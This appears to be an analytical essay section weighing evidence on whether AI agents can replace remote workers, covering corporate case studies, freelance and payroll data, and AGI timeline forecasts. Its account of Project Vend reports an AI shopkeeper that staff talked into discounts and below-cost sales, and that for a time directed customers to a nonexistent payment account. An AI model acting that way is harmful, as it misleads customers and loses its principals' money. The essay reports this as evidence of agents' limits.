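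Altman wrote only that the first agents "may" join the workforce, and programmers are part of the workforce. But his forecast also included a change in the output of companies, and there was little sign of that outside software in 2025.

Newport went further and wrote that nobody knows how to build the promised digital employees. That conclusion now looks weaker than his account of 2025. By June 2026, the agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 still made serious mistakes, but seldom because they couldn't work the controls, so trouble with a drop-down menu is no longer a good example of why agents fail.

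### Klarna's assistant and Anthropic's shop

The most famous early case of AI replacing workers is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it said that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and that this equalled the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

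Klarna kept the assistant, although people who doubt that AI can replace workers often describe it as a failed experiment. In November 2025, the company estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff. The assistant had taken over most routine conversations, but not the whole job of customer service. The figures of 700 and 853 are converted from the amount of work done, so they don't measure how many people lost their jobs.

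In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Staff persuaded the agent to give discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

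In December 2025 Anthropic reported that the shop had mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic had given the job to newer models, but it had also added better tools and required the agent to follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Although a new human manager might need the same rules, engineers had to work out what was going wrong and build safeguards around the agent, which a drop-in worker was not supposed to require.

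### What companies did in 2026

The clearest cases of agents replacing remote workers involve contractors. Nine of the 58 companies in Anthropic's interviews had cut contracted work, including software development, customer support, legal work and administration. Qubit reports that one financial company dropped well over 100 data-processing and software contractors abroad.

It makes sense that agents replaced contractors first. A company that sends work abroad has to describe each task precisely and decide what counts as finished. An agent needs the same description, so the company has already done much of the work of integrating one. Replacing a contractor is therefore weaker evidence that agents are drop-in workers than replacing an employee, whose job may depend on things nobody has written down.

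Only two of the 58 companies said that AI had eliminated a role and put someone out of work. Another five pushed out people who refused to use AI. About two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and one interviewee described buying tokens instead of recruiting. Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mostly to install and support it. Six AI start-ups estimated that without AI they would need four times as many employees on average, although nobody can test such estimates directly.

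TechRadar's *Anthropic says leaders pushing AI can make workers feel watched* gives much lower figures, with about 11% of organisations reducing hiring and 6% cutting contractors. These don't match the counts, since nine of 58 companies is 16%, but they may be shares of the roughly 300 uses of AI rather than of the companies. TechRadar also notes that Anthropic interviewed only businesses that had kept using Claude. Companies that gave it up would presumably report less replacement, so the small number of layoffs in this sample is fairly strong evidence that layoffs caused by AI are rare elsewhere too.

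Some uses of agents replace nobody. One dental office has an agent answer late-night calls that used to go to voicemail, and its receptionist still works during the day.

Anthropic's own staff probably use agents more than the staff of any of these customers. By August 2026, the agents its employees directed were working about six hours for every human hour, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Outside software, contracts processed per legal employee rose 3.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026, deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7-fold, and invoices processed per accounts-payable employee rose 1.4-fold. These gains are large for five months, but they would be much larger if an hour of an agent's work replaced an hour of a person's. Employees also spend about 22% of their time managing agents, according to a Guardian article cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic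 Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

The share of junior staff among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, which the company attributes to AI. But the total number of technical hires was growing, and if it tripled, the company would have hired as many juniors as before. Sales, finance and recruitment grew faster than the technical teams, even though agents were making people in those departments more productive too. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the report shortly before an expected stock-market listing.

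### Why capable agents may spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, think slow adoption is normal. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between a model's abilities, the products developers build with them, and the changes people and organisations make to use those products. They expect these changes to take decades, as they did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came after they redesigned their factories and retrained their workers.

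They also argue that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, so developers can't simply add it to the training data. Where mistakes have serious consequences, employers and regulators will want evidence from real use before they let an agent act alone, and collecting that evidence takes time however capable the agent is.

Anthropic's interviews add another reason for delay. To automate a job, a company often needs the knowledge of the people who do it, and one interviewee said that an expert who helped would be digging his own grave. At one company, managers wanted an automated approval process to double the output of their expert reviewers. The reviewers resisted, and the managers considered offering them gift cards.

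Aschenbrenner could answer that an agent, unlike an electric motor, can adapt to a company as a new employee does. Some evidence supports this. One Anthropic sales representative used AI to build a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three or four hours. Of 100 internal tools that Anthropic's customers built with AI and described in detail, 80 automated tasks that people used to do by hand, and 20 replaced software the company had bought. Integration consists largely of building such tools, so agents that are good at programming can do a growing share of it themselves.

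Even if integration is getting cheaper, employment figures would show the effect late. A company that doesn't want to lay anyone off can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. If 15% of the staff leave each year, the department takes more than four years to halve. But the company would stop hiring at once, and it could let contractors go within months. If agents are replacing people, the first signs should be in job vacancies and freelance work. I think this delay explains why total employment has barely moved, but not why many companies that have already installed AI still see little benefit from it.

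### Using AI, using agents and replacing people

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. The question counts any use, however small, so a law firm could answer yes whether one assistant asked a chatbot to rewrite an email or agents drafted every contract.

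In a survey published in August, *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling means extending agents beyond a trial, which a company can do in one department without cutting any jobs. The share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

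| Evidence | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier |
| McKinsey | Companies with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling agents | 40%, up from 27% a year earlier |
| McKinsey | Respondents reporting any effect of AI on earnings | 37%, unchanged |
| Anthropic's interviews | Claude customers hiring fewer people because of AI | About two-thirds |
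| Anthropic's interviews | Claude customers that cut contractors | 9 of 58 |
| Anthropic's interviews | Claude customers where AI eliminated a role and cost someone a job | 2 of 58 |

McKinsey's result isn't unusual. In a press release from Upwork (2026), the Stanford economist Nick Bloom says that he and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and most reported little measurable impact from AI so far. Some of the benefit may never show up in company accounts. One manager complained to Anthropic's economists that staff who saved ten hours a week with AI were spending the time walking their dogs.

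AI developers' revenue is better evidence that customers value the products, because they keep paying for them. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's was $6 billion in 2024, over $20 billion in 2025 and over $40 billion by mid-August 2026. That growth is very fast but fairly steady. Axios then reported in late September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. If that is right and measures the same thing as the August figure, it would be the first sign of a boom in this record. Either way, revenue also includes ordinary chatbot subscriptions and tools used by programmers who are still employed.

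### What happened to freelancers

Replacement should show up early on freelance sites because a client who no longer needs a person doesn't post the job. Demand for some freelance work began falling well before agents could do much. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's release, demand for easily automated work fell by 21% compared with manual-intensive work.

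The smallest jobs have since declined most. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects on the site fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026).

Spending has held up better than the number of jobs. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) reports that Upwork's transaction volume slipped by about 4% to $966 million in the second quarter of 2026, while spending per active client reached a record. Fiverr, which built its business on small jobs, did worse. Its active buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million in the year to September, while spending per buyer rose 12.9% to $373. Multiplying the two shows that total spending fell by about 18%. Neither site's figures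 isolate the effect of AI, since a weak economy or a competitor could also take customers away.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied who gets hired on Upwork by following 49,610 freelancers through nearly 2.3 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. In those categories, a freelancer's education, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting who would be hired, and the posted hourly rate became more useful. One possible reason is that AI brings weaker freelancers' work close to the standard of better ones, so clients choose on price. That would hurt experienced freelancers, but clients are still hiring people.

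*Work at the Frontier*, a joint study that OpenAI and Upwork published on November 10, found that as AI use grows, clients hiring freelancers want AI skills in more kinds of work and combine tasks in new ways. It also found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings. OpenAI sells the AI, Upwork earns money when clients hire people, and Upwork's assistant, Uma, runs on OpenAI's models. AI-related projects could also have larger budgets in a shrinking market, if clients now do small jobs themselves and hire people only for big ones.

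Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said that clients' AI agents had been posting jobs on the site to find people for tasks the agents couldn't complete, but weren't having much success (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*).

All these figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, which did far better than earlier models on the Remote Labor Index. If it does as well for real clients, larger freelance jobs should start to disappear in 2027.

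### Employees and the young

The strongest evidence of an effect on ordinary employment comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll-software provider in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used these records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers was stable. In an August 2026 update, the economists put the gap for young workers at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

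Critics point out that interest rates rose and technology companies ended a hiring boom at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the result holds when they exclude technology firms, and also when they exclude occupations that people can do remotely. The second check helps rule out explanations based on changes in remote work, but it also means that the gap isn't confined to the jobs Aschenbrenner's agent was supposed to take. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers date similar effects in the United States and Britain from 2022, when no AI agent could do a worker's whole job.

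*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) measured occupations' exposure to AI by how people actually use Claude. It found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations and only tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25, TechInformed reports. Unemployment figures could miss graduates who never find a first job, because they may have no listed occupation. Young people who aren't hired may also be staying in their old jobs, finding different ones or returning to college, according to HR Dive.

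Studies also disagree about whether the harm to workers appears mainly in employment or in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed occupations adjusted mainly through employment and much less through pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was concentrated among the lowest earners, with no significant effect on top earners, which would be odd if agents were taking over the work of well-paid professionals who work at computers.

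In Europe the slowdown also affects experienced staff. The credit insurer Coface and a French research group, the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, compared vacancies since the launch of ChatGPT across occupations in the same sector. In the third quarter of 2026, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies in France, 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026). In France the gap was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for entry-level jobs. Coface and the Observatory don't claim to have isolated the effect of AI. Their findings may be consistent with the stable employment of experienced Americans, because vacancies can fall without anyone losing a job.

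These national figures would not include the contractors abroad whom the financial company dropped, because they weren't on an American payroll and ending their contracts didn't reduce the number of vacancies advertised in France. Anthropic's economists think their findings may be a warning for business service centres, where international companies concentrate this kind of work. Hungary has many of these centres, so large job losses from agents could appear in countries like it before they appear in the United States.

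## When do forecasters now expect such agents?

Forecasts for something like Aschenbrenner's remote worker now range from 2027 to about 2050. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In the spring, the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AGI in 2050. Much of this gap comes from differing definitions. Much of the rest comes from disagreement over how much AI is speeding up its own development, and most of the best evidence on that is secret.

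### What the dates refer to

The AI Futures Project uses three milestones. An automated coder is good enough that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

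An automated coder would satisfy the claim about weeks-long projects, but only in software. A superhuman AI researcher would meet Aschenbrenner's own definition of AGI but would not settle the claim about all remote jobs. Top-expert-dominating AI would satisfy every claim except the one about easy integration, which none of these forecasts covers. It would also be well beyond what he forecast, because an agent could do an accountant's job without matching the world's best accountant. The remote worker he described could therefore arrive before top-expert-dominating AI.

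Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has questions about two other milestones. Its "weakly general AI" has to pass a kind of Turing test, do well in school mathematics and play an old video game, among other things, but it doesn't have to do a job. Its "first general AI system" also has to assemble a model car, which remote work doesn't require.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is closer to office work, but it requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation that is hard to automate could therefore delay AGI for years. The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

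Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025, he had said five to ten years.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Claims it would satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds | Weeks-long projects, if agents do them alone and dependably |
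| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Weeks-long projects, in AI research |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | All except easy integration |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Weeks-long projects, in AI research |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None directly |
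| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Probably all except easy integration |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None directly |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | All except easy integration |

OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, and it falls three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is making strong progress towards the target.

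### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate programming and then reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. One of its authors, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the explosion in AI abilities, but his median was 2028.

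Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, checked its numerical predictions against actual progress. In February 2026, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, progress at 75% of the predicted pace would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would bring it in early 2028.

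The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI had sped up AI research by only 17% of what the scenario predicted. That speed-up is the measure closest to what agents accomplish at work, so the objection is serious. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Research speed had still fallen short when the authors measured it.

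The group has also moved its own dates in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland put a 10% chance on a date before June 2027 and another 10% on a date after October 2070.

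By then the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs. Suppose AI currently makes programmers u times as fast, and the excess over 1 doubles every d months. If an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, then:

months to an automated coder = d × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of u = 2 and a doubling time of d = 5 months, which puts the automated coder 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time closer to 3.6 months, which would move the date to November 2027. But Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the current speed-up, taken from METR's trial with programmers, is only 1.04. With that speed-up and a five-month doubling time, the date would be spring 2030. Forecasters who agree on the trend can therefore differ by two years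 because they disagree about how useful agents are today.

### The November revisions

METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025 changed several forecasts within days. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

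They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent growth in models' "research taste", their skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, while extending what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave February 2027 when restricted to cases that matched the new speed-up, and a later date when the cases also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. All of the group's forecasters now think 2027 is more likely than not. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, gives Lifland's previous median as about 2030 and puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

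This is a lot to conclude from evidence that few people can examine. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted material also had more than one plausible interpretation. METR's estimate covers "well specified tasks", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* points out, and agents already do best on those tasks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of those most alarmed, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. It also reports that most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still expect them in a few years, not a few months.

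But the acceleration surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down. A longer pause in 2027 could delay such agents past Aschenbrenner's deadline without proving these forecasters wrong.

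### Why forecasters disagree

Forecasters who expect time horizons to keep doubling every few months still have to choose what horizon and success rate would count as doing the job. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required for an automated coder, at 80% success, from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

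In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt thought it unlikely that agents would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Extrapolating from METR's latest results now suggests that agents will reach that level within a few months before or after that date.

The kind of task matters at least as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. By these estimates, an agent that can do a two-month software project that is easy to check might manage only a day or so of ordinary company work. Naam's comparison with staff use at OpenAI and Google also finds a gap, but a much larger one. He thinks the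 gap is widening, while Redwood Research thinks it isn't growing quickly.

Forecasters also differ on whether agents must learn on the job as people do. In April, Hassabis named continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems, but he has since moved his date closer, so he presumably expects solutions soon. Patel, who considers such learning essential, gave even odds for 2032. The AI Futures Project's method doesn't treat it separately. If agents forget what they learned yesterday, they speed programmers up less, so the trend already reflects the weakness. This works only if the weakness doesn't become more important as others disappear. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead raises that possibility about different weaknesses. He thinks agents' poor judgement of evidence and failure to do what people intend could come to hold back the automated coder, and that the trend might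 then slow.

The most consequential disagreement is over how much AI speeds up its own development, because faster research would solve the other problems sooner. Anthropic employees who use its best internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. Yet the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. Employees may be overestimating, but research also needs computing power for experiments, and writing code faster doesn't provide more of it. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

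### Karpathy's decade

In 2025, Andrej Karpathy spoke of the decade of the agent and put AGI about a decade away. He thought agents lacked continual learning and were poor at using computers.

In October 2026 he described a very different situation, estimating that about 5,000 people have access to internal systems that can do years of expert work in weeks, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He wrote that most professionals still see only a modest benefit. ilSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* notes that the numbers are deliberately rough. He finds the gains clearest where people can state a goal and check the result.

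His two views conflict less than they seem to. Years of work on problems with checkable answers are not equivalent to an employee who can handle whatever the office needs that week. But on his account, a full decade looks too long for agents in software and mathematics. Only a few thousand people have these systems, which also matters for the deadline because Aschenbrenner described a worker that ordinary companies could hire.

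### Whose dates deserve more weight?

Todd compared forecasts with the past 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting world events, underestimated it most. Most forecasters had expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress. The institute's 2050 date also comes from a survey conducted in April and May, before the strongest current models and METR's report came out. That date is therefore a weak guide to when agents will be able to do most remote jobs, as opposed to all of them.

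AI companies' leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that forecast testable and judged it unlikely to come true. With early 2027 almost here, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models, according to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

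In Todd's comparison, the forecasters who expected fast progress did better mainly on benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore a better reason to trust someone's date for a capable agent than their date for one that companies can easily put to work.

### Earlier grades for the essay

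Most reviews of *Situational Awareness* have assessed its forecasts about computing power, investment and politics, and have said little about remote workers. One reader checked its numbers in June 2025 and found that effective compute was growing roughly as predicted, but revenue was several months behind. The evidence on agents included a few test scores, such as 58% for OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent on WebArena, a test of using websites. From these and other results, the reader estimated that unhobbling was adding between 0.2 and 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, which is consistent with almost any view of the forecast.

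In March 2026 another reader had Claude grade the essay, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. Claude wrote the substantive analysis, and the reader supplied the prompts and decided how to present it. The essay's clearest miss was revenue, because Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure Claude found was $60 billion. That grade is now partly out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd, although Aschenbrenner had in mind a single large company.

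AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, from autumn 2025, does address the remote worker. It quotes a later passage of the essay in which such agents "start to widely automate" software engineering and other cognitive jobs by 2027/28. This is the closest Aschenbrenner came to dating the effect on employment, and it allows up to a year longer for that effect than for the agents themselves. The reviewer's instinct was that this wouldn't happen, mostly because agents usually failed when they tried to use a computer, but the reviewer admitted that the same instinct had been wrong about a lot of recent progress. The best agents now finish about half of much longer computer tasks, which weakens the reviewer's main reason for doubt.

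Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, judged Aschenbrenner's forecasts more favorably than Claude did. Using evidence up to May 21, 2026, he found substantial support for most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure, and little for those about politics. He left the date of AGI open and did not grade drop-in workers separately. In his view, Aschenbrenner forecasts well when the outcome depends on a measurable trend and badly when it depends on coalitions and elections. The remote worker forecast falls somewhere between the two, because agents' abilities have followed trends quite closely, but their use at work depends on managers, staff and customers.
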